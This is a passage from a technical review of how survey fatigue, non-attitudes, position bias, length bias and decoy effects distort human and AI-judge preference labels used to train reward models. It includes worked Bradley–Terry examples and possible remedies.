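Motivation falls as a survey goes on, but the effect is hard to measure because the last questions usually differ from the early ones. In *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) therefore randomized the order of questions. Their in-person surveys in rural Liberia and Malawi lasted 2.5 hours on average. An additional hour raised the probability of skipping a question by 10 to 64%. The extra hour also lowered reported food spending by 25%, because skipped items add nothing to a household's total. The effects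 were similar in phone surveys whose questions people already knew, which suggests that mental burden causes much of the fatigue.

Online surveys show the same tendency. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite earlier experiments in which people skipped more questions and wrote shorter answers near the end, and in which longer questionnaires drew more "don't know" answers. But length does not always matter. *Surely Shorter is Better?* compared versions of the European Social Survey designed to take 50 and 35 minutes in Austria in 2021. The shorter version had a slightly higher response rate but no clear advantage in data quality. The effect of cutting 15 minutes may be too small to detect, and a questionnaire that changes topics is less monotonous than a labeling shift.

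Evidence from labeling itself is more limited. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelers marked fewer tweets as hateful or offensive as they went on. The design could not separate fatigue from other causes, such as a changing standard of what counts as offensive.

Collecting more labels can average out the random errors of tired labelers, but not a shift in judgment that they share. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, averaging is also less effective when labelers who share working conditions make correlated errors.

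### When there is no opinion to report

Satisficing theory assumes that respondents would give better answers if they put in enough effort. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey respondents have no opinion on the issue they are asked about. According to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of his results, the same person's answers months apart on several political issues correlated so weakly that they looked almost random. People without an opinion still answer, either to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

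A *constructed preference* falls between a settled opinion and a non-attitude. A person forms it while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. For instance, people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate". The form of the question can even reverse a preference, since some people choose A over B in a direct comparison but rate B higher.

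Some constructed preferences are useful for training a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a labeler who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry formula would represent as a reward gap of 1.1. This interpretation is wrong if the labeler has no preference, or if the choice varies with wording or presentation order, since the reward model should not learn those effects.

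### The same person, the same text, a different score

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such instability in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a scale up to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

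By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

Both overall rates need caution. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% of them inconsistent, so the 19.9% rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, so in about half of them the person was scoring a response that was at least slightly different. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 observations came from prompts that differed in a way that should affect the score. For example, one prompt asked how a school records pupils' grades, while its partner asked about pupils' personal details more broadly.

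The better evidence from PluriHarms comes from three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. Of the paired ratings, 29% differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. One person gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

A larger sample would remove only the wording effects that cancel out in the group average. For two prompts about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points, but the means were nearly equal, at 48 and 49. For the reactor prompts, 24% changed by that much and the mean fell from 80 to 65, a difference that more raters would not remove.

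In PRISM, the researchers also found 44 cases in which a person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They classified these cases by hand.

| Classification | Cases | Mean difference | Example of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | 36.5 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
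| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | 22.0 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections: 63 and 85 |

These categories are interpretations. The researchers classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, but they had defined that category largely by whether the content offered a plausible basis for a preference. They also selected the cases for being inconsistent, so 57% is not the share of non-attitudes in PRISM as a whole. PRISM participants scored several models' answers side by side at the start of a conversation, so the same greeting may have scored 10 next to a better reply and 100 next to a worse one.

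To see whether inconsistency affects the pooled judgments, Ghafouri and colleagues took each person's ratings in PluriHarms on each theme of harm, such as privacy, and divided their variance by the variance expected if the same person's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the ratings vary about as much within the theme as they would in a random group. People with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest, and the correlation between a person's ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65.

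PluriHarms reports that removing the more inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulation, with five raters per prompt, 17 labels flipped when only the more consistent half took part and 11 when only the less consistent half did. Seventeen flips are 11% of the 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts. The ratio also penalizes raters who distinguish between mild and severe prompts on the same theme, so some of the "inconsistent" raters may be the more discerning ones.

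Ghafouri and colleagues address the objection that a richer noise model, with extra parameters for each annotator or item, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that the less consistent raters were systematically more lenient, which ordinary noise models handle poorly. They add that a missing preference should be treated differently from one that depends on wording. For the same reason, they doubt that the errors average out in large datasets.

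Another objection is that the inconsistency is just inattention. The researchers answer that it persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items reliably. Some may also object that diagnosing these problems is too expensive, but the researchers reply that a developer can begin with a small set of repeated items. They concede that training may come to rely less on human preferences, and that nobody has yet shown how common these problems are elsewhere or that filtering by consistency yields a better reward model.

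Nearly all of this evidence concerns ratings rather than comparisons, and no algorithm chose the items adaptively. Someone whose scores drift by 20 points may still pick the same answer every time they compare the same two, so the rates above cannot be used to infer how often people would reverse a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better, but many selection rules avoid those pairs.

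### How adaptive selection adds to the problem

Adaptive selection can increase low-effort answering because many selection rules favor close pairs, which makes the average query harder. These rules also tend to leave the closest pairs until late, when respondents are least motivated.

Fatigue adds to the difficulty of close comparisons only if the same person answers throughout. A robot's owner who answers 30 queries in a row will see the closest pairs at the end, when they are most tired. If hundreds of labelers share a project, many will see the late, close pairs at the start of a shift. Their fatigue then depends on how long they have worked that day, not on how far the model has progressed.

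An invented example shows the effect of the harder mix. Suppose respondents fall back on "pick the longer answer" in 40% of close pairs and 10% of other pairs. If 20% of the queries are close pairs, the share of such answers is

$$0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.1=16\%$$

If a selection rule raises the share of close pairs to 70%, it becomes

$$0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.1=31\%$$

The share nearly doubles although nobody has become less careful on either kind of pair.

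On a tied pair, 40% of respondents choose the longer output by habit and the other 60% split evenly, so the longer output wins 70% of the time. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If fatigue raises the habitual share from 40% to 60% by the end of the session, the longer output wins 80% of the time and the apparent gap grows to 1.39.

Low-effort answers also distort results on easy pairs, but they affect the ranking less. Suppose the shorter output is better by 3 and 10% of respondents pick the longer one by habit. The longer output then wins 14% of the time instead of 5%, which shrinks the fitted gap from 3 to 1.8 but still ranks the shorter output higher.

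The damage also depends on which shortcut people take. If respondents choose at random in 40% of cases, a tied pair stays at 50–50 and a true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3. Non-attitudes that produce random choices therefore waste answers. They are less harmful than a shortcut many respondents share, such as choosing the longer response, which trains the reward model to favor length.

The more likely problem depends partly on why the pair is close. Two friendly greetings are close because they hardly differ, and the labeler may have no opinion about them. A blunt answer and a tactful one may be close because each has a different strength, and the labeler may construct a preference from whichever strength comes to mind first. D-optimal design favors contrasting features, so it should produce fewer non-attitudes and more constructed preferences than entropy sampling, although no study has tested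 this.

### Do hard choices make people more careful?

An opposing view is that close pairs keep labelers interested. Labelers may stop reading after a run of obvious choices, and evenly matched answers give them a reason to compare. PRISM offers some support for this view, because some of its most erratic scores went to simple greetings that took almost no thought to judge.

Market researchers once commonly believed that utility balance (offering options of nearly equal utility) reduces response errors. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* describes this belief as "popular wisdom", but in Hauser and Toubia's own data, errors were at least as large with utility-balanced questions as with a fixed set. Response errors matter in practice because they can limit the benefit of adapting questions. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) recall that an early method for adapting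 choice questions improved accuracy only when response errors were low.

Supporters of the view can also point out that people take longer over close choices. But this would happen even if they were no more careful than usual. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick decisions, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. A more cautious person sets a higher threshold. If a is the threshold and v the average rate at which evidence builds up, the chance of picking the better option follows the Bradley–Terry formula with Δ = 2av, and the average decision time in suitable units is

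$$T=a^2\,\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{\Delta/2}$$

Raters take about 1.7 times as long to judge an exact tie as a pair with a gap of 3, even when they are equally cautious on both. Slower answers on close pairs therefore don't prove that raters are taking more care.

The model also suggests why people might give up on such pairs. If a respondent with an effective gap of 0.4 doubles the threshold, the gap becomes 0.8 and the chance of picking the better option rises from 60% to 69%, but the decision takes nearly four times as long. A labeler who earns a fixed amount per query has little reason to spend the extra time. However, psychologists designed the model for decisions that take a second or two, and reading two long answers may work differently.

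Researchers could test whether close pairs engage people by showing the same close pairs to two groups and asking about each pair twice. One group would see them mixed with easy pairs, and the other would see them one after another. If close pairs engage people, the second group should repeat its choices at least as reliably as the first.

### Tie buttons and forced choices

The simplest remedy is to let respondents report that they see no difference. Bıyık and colleagues model an "About Equal" option with a parameter δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive:

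$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-\Delta}},\qquad P(B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+\Delta}}$$

$$P(\text{equal})=(e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

At δ = 0, the person perceives every difference and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. At δ = 1, a person comparing two equally good outputs answers "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each output 27% of the time. With a gap of 3, the person picks the better output 88% of the time, answers "About Equal" 10% of the time and picks the worse output 2% of the time. The program can also learn a separate δ for each person.

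Used this way, the "About Equal" button loses no information. With δ = 1, an answer on an exactly tied pair carries Fisher information of 0.29 about the gap, compared with 0.25 for a forced choice. But the simulated users who made fewer mistakes with the option followed the formula exactly and never clicked the button to save time. The researchers' studies with people used only forced choices.

Real respondents might well use the button as a shortcut. Suppose the true gap is 3 and 20% of people click "About Equal" without thinking. Fitting the formula above with δ = 1 will then give an estimated gap of about 1.9, which is considerably too low but still ranks the better output higher. This bias toward zero can replace a bias toward one kind of output. In the earlier example of a tied pair, if the 40% who would have picked the longer answer clicked "About Equal" instead, the reward model would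 learn no preference for length from that pair.

"About equal" and "can't tell" also mean different things. A person who compares two medical answers and finds them equally good is reporting a small gap in quality. If someone can't tell because they know no medicine, recording their response as a tie would wrongly imply that the answers are close. Offering both buttons can keep these responses separate, so that the "can't tell" queries can go to someone else.

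Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Critics say it encourages satisficing, while supporters argue that having no opinion is a valid answer and that forcing people to give one lowers data quality. Eckman and colleagues report that when half of the labelers in one experiment had a "don't know" button, fewer than 3% chose it, and the distribution of labels did not change. In another study, labelers who could flag uncertainty did so more often for certain genres of text, and the trained model also performed poorly on those genres. Neither study used an algorithm that selected close pairs, so the 3% figure is a poor estimate of how often people would use the button in an adaptive stream.

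Forcing a choice can reveal preferences too weak for people to notice. If 55% of respondents choose A when they have to pick, the fitted reward gap is 0.2, even though all of them might have reported a tie if allowed. But a shortcut shared by respondents could also produce the 55%. Forced choice therefore works best when other influences on the answer are random or the designer has balanced them between the two outputs.

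A more elaborate format asks annotators for degrees of preference and hesitation. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared one such format with a binary choice and a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was 17.9% higher than with binary choice, labeling took 15.7% less time, and quality declined less over long sessions. But each format had only five annotators, so a few diligent people could account for the result. Higher agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because annotators who take the same shortcut will agree with one another.

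### Catching careless answers

Some web surveys ask people to slow down when they click through too quickly. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which these prompts slowed respondents without making them quit early. Slower answers are not necessarily better, but a prompt can at least rule out choices made without reading. Reading two 200-word responses at 250 words a minute takes more than a minute and a half, so someone who chooses within five seconds has not read both in full.

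A fixed minimum time per comparison would often flag careful labelers, because they can recognize a useless response from its first line. A fast choice is more suspicious when the reward model predicts a tie, so a program could prompt labelers only on those pairs. Even then, the model may be wrong and the labeler may have seen an obvious difference. Discarding all fast choices on predicted ties would remove some of the evidence that would correct the model.

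Attention checks have a related weakness, because they can catch people who never read the answers but not those who give up only when the choice is difficult. Surveys sometimes include an instruction such as "Choose yellow below", and labeling projects insert items with known answers. An item with a known answer has to be easy, but Krosnick's theory predicts the most satisficing on hard items. In the invented example, suppose the longer answer is clearly worse in every check. A respondent who falls back on length in 10% of easy pairs and 40% of close pairs will pass five such checks in a row 59% of the time.

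Developers cannot simply recruit more consistent people either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio.

Response times can help here if developers analyze them for each rater instead of applying one limit to everyone. A rater who spends 90 seconds on close pairs in the first hour and 15 seconds in the third has probably changed strategy, even if they still answer every easy pair correctly. For this, researchers need to know who answered, when, and after how long a break. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the preference datasets available for analysis often include timestamps, but they do not reliably identify the rater and usually omit time on task and breaks.

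## Option position and the other options on the screen, for people and AI judges

One shortcut is to pick an output by its position on the screen, which requires no reading. Survey researchers call a shift toward the first option *primacy* and one toward the last option *recency*. They measure both with split-ballot experiments, in which a random half of the sample sees the options in one order and the other half sees them reversed. The two halves hold the same opinions on average, so a systematic difference between them comes from the order. If 55% choose an option when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the shift toward the first option is 0.2 on the scale of the reward gap.

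Survey respondents tend to favor earlier options when they read the list themselves (primacy) and later options when an interviewer reads it aloud (recency). The usual explanation is satisficing. People reading the list start at the top and may stop at the first acceptable option, while people hearing it have little time to think about the first option before the next one and remember the last one best.

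Ohio elections provide a large natural experiment because the state rotates the order of candidates' names between precincts. In 1998, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick reported that order had affected vote shares in 48% of 118 races from 1992, nearly always favoring the first name, by 2.5 percentage points on average. The effect was stronger where the ballot omitted party labels or the race had drawn little publicity. In an even two-way race, 2.5 points is a push of only 0.05.

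These results don't clearly predict what happens in a comparison query. Labelers read the outputs, which suggests primacy, but each output may be hundreds of words long, so the second is fresher in memory when they choose. Someone who watches two robot clips in a row is more like a survey respondent who hears the options than one who reads them.

### Swapping the answers for human labelers

The largest test of position effects in people comes from *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of 30 language models in ten Indian languages. Workers read a question and two answers on a smartphone, chose one or declared a tie, and explained their choice aloud. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped, and the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average, both for people and for GPT-4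 as judge. People also chose the two positions about equally often. Since every model's answers appeared equally often in each position, this is good evidence against a large average preference for either position.

The 90% figure is weaker evidence because a majority vote hides individual changes of mind. If each person picks the more popular answer 87% of the time, two majority verdicts match 91% of the time, but one person's two choices match only 77% of the time. The study also compared every pair of models, so many pairs probably had a clear winner.

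Consistency is a poor measure of a moderate push toward the first position. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a respondent comparing outputs with a gap of 3 makes the same choice in both orders 91.0% of the time without a push and 90.3% of the time with a push of 0.4. On an exact tie, the same push lowers consistency only from 50% to 48%, but it raises the share of first-position choices from 50% to 60%. Counting how often each position wins is therefore a better way to detect a push, especially since low consistency can come from random variation alone.

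By that count, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found a slight lean toward the second answer. Labelers preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a push of 0.13 if position were the only cause. The lean was relatively larger among "slightly better" verdicts, at 18.5% for the second answer and 14.8% for the first.

However, stronger models may have written more of the second answers. In separate helpfulness ratings, the second answer scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, which fits this explanation. But the labelers gave those ratings while looking at both answers, so position could have influenced them too. Judging the same pairs in reverse order would help separate the two explanations.

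People may remember a pair when they see it again in reverse order. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine-translation evaluation, measured position effects only in AI judges. A split ballot avoids this problem, but it measures only the group's average position effect, not each person's.

Neither human study used adaptively chosen queries. A bias toward one position changes more answers when the two options are closely matched, so a stream of such pairs could show a much clearer position effect than *PARIKSHA* did.

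### Position effects in AI judges

AI feedback costs far less than human labels, but Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list position bias among its drawbacks. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest chose the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%.

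Newer AI judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert preferences. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models were generally less biased than small, cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 (8.3 points) was more biased than GPT-5.4-mini (1.3).

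Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, instead estimated a position term, which corresponds to the push b, for 15 judges. Their judges compared answers built from known numbers of true and false statements. The two studies share five judges.

| Judge | First position's distance from 50% (Norman and colleagues) | Position term, positive for first place (Xu and colleagues) |
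|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points | −0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 points | +1.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points | +0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 points | −0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.3 points | +1.18 |

The rankings hardly agree, partly because of noise, since Xu and colleagues had only one to five sets of answers for each of these judges. The measures also differ, because a position effect changes the win share only when it changes the verdict. The direction of the effect can also depend on the material. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found a bias toward the second position. Moving the answer that people preferred from first to second raised AI–human agreement from 63% to 69%.

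Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to judge 29 evenly matched pairs 50 times each and reported that the first answer won the majority on 72% of the pairs. Xu and colleagues, however, found that the same model favored the second position. Part of Yagubyan's 72% may reflect a preference for particular answers rather than the first position, because the paper describes the order as random across trials but also treats "response A" as the one presented first.

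*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported that swapping the order of two answers changed GPT-4's verdict more often when its scores for them were close. Lin Shi and colleagues later found the same pattern in a much larger study of position bias. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested it on texts that people had rated, so their measure of closeness did not depend on the AI judge. Six small judges compared school texts for readability and student essays for quality, seeing every pair in both orders. On readability, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the farthest quarter. For the small open model Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 9% and 46%.

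The direction of the position bias reversed between the two tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent, it chose the first position 97% of the time on the readability pairs but 3% of the time on the essays. Both Ministral models reversed in the same way. A developer therefore cannot measure a judge's position bias on one kind of prompt and apply the correction to another. A near-zero average over mixed prompts, such as the 1.3 points for GPT-5.4-mini on MT-Bench, could also result from strong biases in opposite directions cancelling out.

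Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm. Reversing a verdict changes the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood by |Δ|, the difference between the two options' scores, which is near zero for a close pair. Across their 12 combinations of judge and task, success at recovering the human ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs but only 0.25 with consistency on close ones.

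The argument holds for their design, in which the judge saw each pair in both orders, so a verdict that changed with the order amounted to a tie. If a program asks only once and always uses the same order, these unstable verdicts all favor one position instead of canceling out. A rule that mostly selects close pairs also collects few far pairs to correct the ranking. Brocai and Becker themselves expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve.

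Other 2026 studies seem to disagree about position bias, but they tested different kinds of pairs. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in chatbot answers, eight judges changed their verdict 31% of the time on average when the answers were swapped, and the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time. In one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini chose the same position in both orders on 79% of pairs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, called position bias negligible after five judges showed a net preference of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, each pair in that test consisted of two identical answers, and the judges could declare a tie. A judge can declare a tie between identical answers just by recognizing that the text is the same, but it has to assess quality when two different answers are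 equally good.

### What an AI judge has in common with a survey respondent

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models for five survey effects, including acquiescence and primacy. They took questions from a Pew Research panel, changed each in a way known to affect people, and collected 50 answers per version. To test response order, they reversed the options of 271 questions. No model reproduced the human pattern on all five effects. All nine also changed their answers in response to typos or scrambled letters, which had not affected people in earlier studies.

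People are easier to influence when they are unsure of their opinion, but seven of the nine models tested by Tjuatja and colleagues showed no such link. This seems to conflict with the finding that AI judges are most sensitive to position on close pairs. However, Tjuatja and colleagues measured uncertainty by how much a model's answers to an opinion question varied, whereas the later studies measured the difference in quality between two texts. The nine models were also from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so the evidence from comparisons is more relevant to current judges.

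In *Old Experience Helps*, Li (2025) applied survey remedies to AI labelers. Three sizes of Llama 3.1 classified 816 biomedical papers. Li then shuffled the options, moved them within the prompt, or asked which categories did *not* apply. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, with fewer changes for the larger models. In rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable by this test.

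Li compares this behavior to satisficing but attributes it to a different mechanism. A language model of this kind reads from left to right, so what it computes about the second option can include information about the first, but not the other way round. Measures meant to reduce satisficing in people, such as shorter shifts or better pay, would not remove this asymmetry.

If every query starts a new conversation, an AI judge doesn't tire or remember earlier pairs, so earlier queries cannot affect it. This also avoids the memory problem that *FiRE* describes and lets a developer ask about the same pair in both orders. A developer who puts 50 pairs into one long prompt to save money loses these advantages.

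However, repeated calls to one AI judge share the same push toward a position, whereas different labelers may lean in different directions and partly cancel out. Among the judges tested by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly repeatable (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but had position biases of more than 10 points. A judge with no randomness and a push of 0.4 toward the first position will wrongly choose the first output whenever the second is better by less than 0.4, and will repeat the error if asked again in the same order.

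### Random placement and the position term

The simplest remedy is to flip a coin for each query to decide which output comes first. Unlike random question order, this is fully compatible with adaptive selection, because the rule can choose the pair before the coin decides the placement. With a push b toward the first position, the better output wins at an average rate of

$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta+b)}}+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\Delta-b)}}\right]$$

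On a tied pair, the average over the two orders is exactly 50%, so the average push disappears. On other pairs, the fitted gap is slightly too small. With a true gap of Δ = 1 and a position push of b = 0.4, the two orders give 0.802 and 0.646, which average 0.724 compared with a true 0.731, and the fitted gap is 0.96. The shrinkage grows with the push. Xu and colleagues estimated a position term of −2.40 for the model DeepSeek-chat, and a push of that size shrinks a gap of 1 to 0.33. For a strongly biased judge, random placement therefore keeps two outputs in the right order but greatly understates the gap between them.

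Assigning positions by coin flip also takes enough queries to balance out. With six queries, as in the *CRED* user study, 22% of runs would put the program's predicted favorite in the same position at least five times. Alternating its position would prevent this.

Some programs let the selection rule decide the placement. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the rule chose among ordered pairs, so it also determined which output came first. A rule that maximizes information may put the weaker output in the favored position, because this makes the judge's choice less certain and therefore more informative. If position favors the first output by 0.4, a gap of 1 between the outputs shrinks to 0.6 when the better one comes second and grows to 1.4 when it comes first.

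The program can instead estimate the push. Let L₁ be the log-odds of choosing A when A comes first and L₂ the log-odds when it comes second. Then

$$L_1=\Delta+b,\qquad L_2=\Delta-b$$

$$\Delta=\frac{L_1+L_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{L_1-L_2}{2}$$

If A wins 80% of the time in first place and 65% in second, the gap is 1.0 and the push is 0.38. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent result and shows that the pair's gap and the push cannot be separated using only one order. It also notes that a single verdict is not a probability, so the estimate needs many swapped pairs.

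One position term can apply to many pairs, so not every pair has to be shown in both orders. The logistic regression that fits a reward model subtracts the features of the second output from those of the first, and the position term is an intercept, a constant added to every comparison. Random placement lets the regression estimate this constant separately from the effects of the features. If the program always shows the longer answer first, the effects of position and length are hard to separate. Given the reversals that Brocai and Becker found, different kinds of prompts may also need separate position terms.

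A position term corrects the bias but cannot recover the information lost to it. On a tied pair, an answer from a judge with a push of 2.4 carries 0.08 units of Fisher information about the gap instead of 0.25, so the program needs about three times as many answers to estimate the gap as precisely.

Another common remedy is to show an AI judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik found that this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The method doubles the number of judge calls, and a large share of the verdicts on close pairs will become ties. Those ties are worth keeping because they are evidence of a small gap between the options, and discarding them would waste many of the queries that the selection rule ranked as most valuable.

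### Why a taste for length is harder to remove

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their length or formatting. Soumik's AI judges were biased much more by formatting than by position. On pairs with the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the version with headings and bullet points to plain prose. On 30 of these pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators averaged 57%.

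It is tempting to add another term for length and let the data determine its size. Xu and colleagues prove that this doesn't work. Write θ for an output's quality, x for its length and c for the judge's taste for length. The log-odds of choosing output A over B, with A first, are

$$(\theta_A-\theta_B)+c\,(x_A-x_B)+b$$

If we add δ times its length to each output's quality and subtract δ from c, the two changes cancel and every predicted choice stays the same, whatever the value of δ. For example, if a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time, the long answer may be better by 1 and the judge indifferent to length, or the two answers may be equally good and the judge's taste for length may add 1. From comparisons alone, we can estimate only the sum of the quality difference and the length effect. The position term does not have this problem, because the same output can appear in either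 position.

In 48 sets of real AI judgments, changing c and refitting the qualities left the log-likelihood unchanged to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, so the problem does not come from having too little data. Adaptive selection cannot solve it by choosing better pairs from the same pool.

A program that reports a "debiased" score relies on an assumption, typically that quality and length are unrelated. Where Xu and colleagues made that true by design, the correction raised the share of best answers that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. On real news summaries, where longer ones tended to be better, it lowered that share from 52% to 43%. Asking in both orders and taking a majority vote had no effect on the length problem.

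Xu and colleagues tested two approaches. The first uses a small set of trusted comparisons to decide whether to apply the correction. With ten or more of these, the program never applied the correction where length was a legitimate sign of quality, but it also left it off in many cases where it would have helped. The second compares a short and a long version of the same content. Quality then cancels out, so the comparison measures c directly. This works only if the extra words add nothing, which is easier to ensure for empty phrases than for examples or explanations.

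The proof doesn't depend on who answers, so it also applies to human labelers. But with people, the developer first has to decide whether a preference for length is an error. If the reward model is supposed to learn what its users like, c may be part of what it should learn.

### Three or more outputs

Some queries show three or more outputs and ask for the best. The standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives option k the probability

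$$P(k)=\frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}$$

The ratio of A's probability to B's is then e<sup>θ<sub>A</sub>−θ<sub>B</sub></sup>, whatever else is on the screen. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and people violate it in several known ways.

In the *attraction effect*, people become more likely to choose option B over option A when a third option, the decoy, is added that is clearly worse than B but not clearly worse than A. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) adapts for language models an experiment by Huber and colleagues (1982), in which people chose between a cheaper product and a higher-quality one, with or without a decoy. With chatbot responses, A might be accurate but long, B brief but less accurate, and the decoy as brief as B but even less accurate.

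Suppose A and B each win half the time when only those two are shown, but adding the decoy gives 40% to A, 57% to B and 3% to the decoy. The fitted gap between B and A changes from 0 to ln(57/40), or 0.35. No fixed set of scores can produce both results. The standard model doesn't even allow an added option to raise B's share.

In the *compromise effect*, an option is chosen more often when a new option makes it the middle choice. A medium-length answer may look too long next to a short one but reasonable once a very long one appears. A near-duplicate has the opposite effect of a decoy because it draws choices away from the option it resembles. If A and B are tied and the third option is a copy of B, half of the respondents may still choose A while the other half split between the copies. The model would then score A higher than B by ln 2, or about 0.69.

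Showing only two outputs at a time avoids all three effects within a query, so *RLHF and IIA* (2023) finds the problem mild for ordinary pairwise data and more serious for new query formats. However, a third output can distort even pairwise data when people disagree. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard RLHF chose the majority favorite, B, when the data contained only B and R. When the data also included a third option, G, standard RLHF gave nearly all the probability to R.

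An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose 55% of people prefer B to R, 55% prefer B to G, and 95% prefer R to G. With 100 answers on each pair, R has the most wins and the fitted model puts it 0.44 ahead of B. If an adaptive selection rule treats R against G as settled and asks only ten people about it, B leads R by 0.05. The respondents are the same in both cases and nobody makes a mistake, but the way the rule allocates queries changes which output ranks first.

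Whether adaptive selection makes attraction and compromise effects more likely depends on the selection rule, and none of these studies tests this. Entropy sampling favors options with similar predicted probabilities, so it should avoid an obviously bad decoy. It may still pick one that is only slightly worse than its neighbor, and people can easily notice even a small difference between two otherwise similar answers. Rules that favor large gaps are more likely to include a clearly worse option, but that option acts as a decoy only if it resembles one of the others more than the rest.

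An optimal design favors sets of answers with high Fisher information, which for a single choice is the variance of the options' features, weighted by their choice probabilities. If equally good answers differ only on a scale from brief (−1) to detailed (+1), a set at −1, 0 and +1 has a variance of 0.67, while a set with one answer at −1 and two at +1 has 0.89. The design therefore leaves out the middle option that a compromise effect needs and pairs two similar answers against a different one. If the two similar answers are equally good, they may split the vote, and if one is slightly worse, it may act as a decoy for the other. When answers differ in several independent ways, the design can spread three of them apart and gains less from pairing similar ones.

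A developer can test for these effects by showing some of the same pairs without the third output. If the ratio of A's wins to B's changes by more than chance would explain, the standard model doesn't fit the larger sets, and pairs are the safer format.

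## How earlier queries change later answers

Option position and decoys affect a choice through what is on the screen at the time. Earlier screens also affect the choice, and researchers use "order effect" for several different ways this happens.

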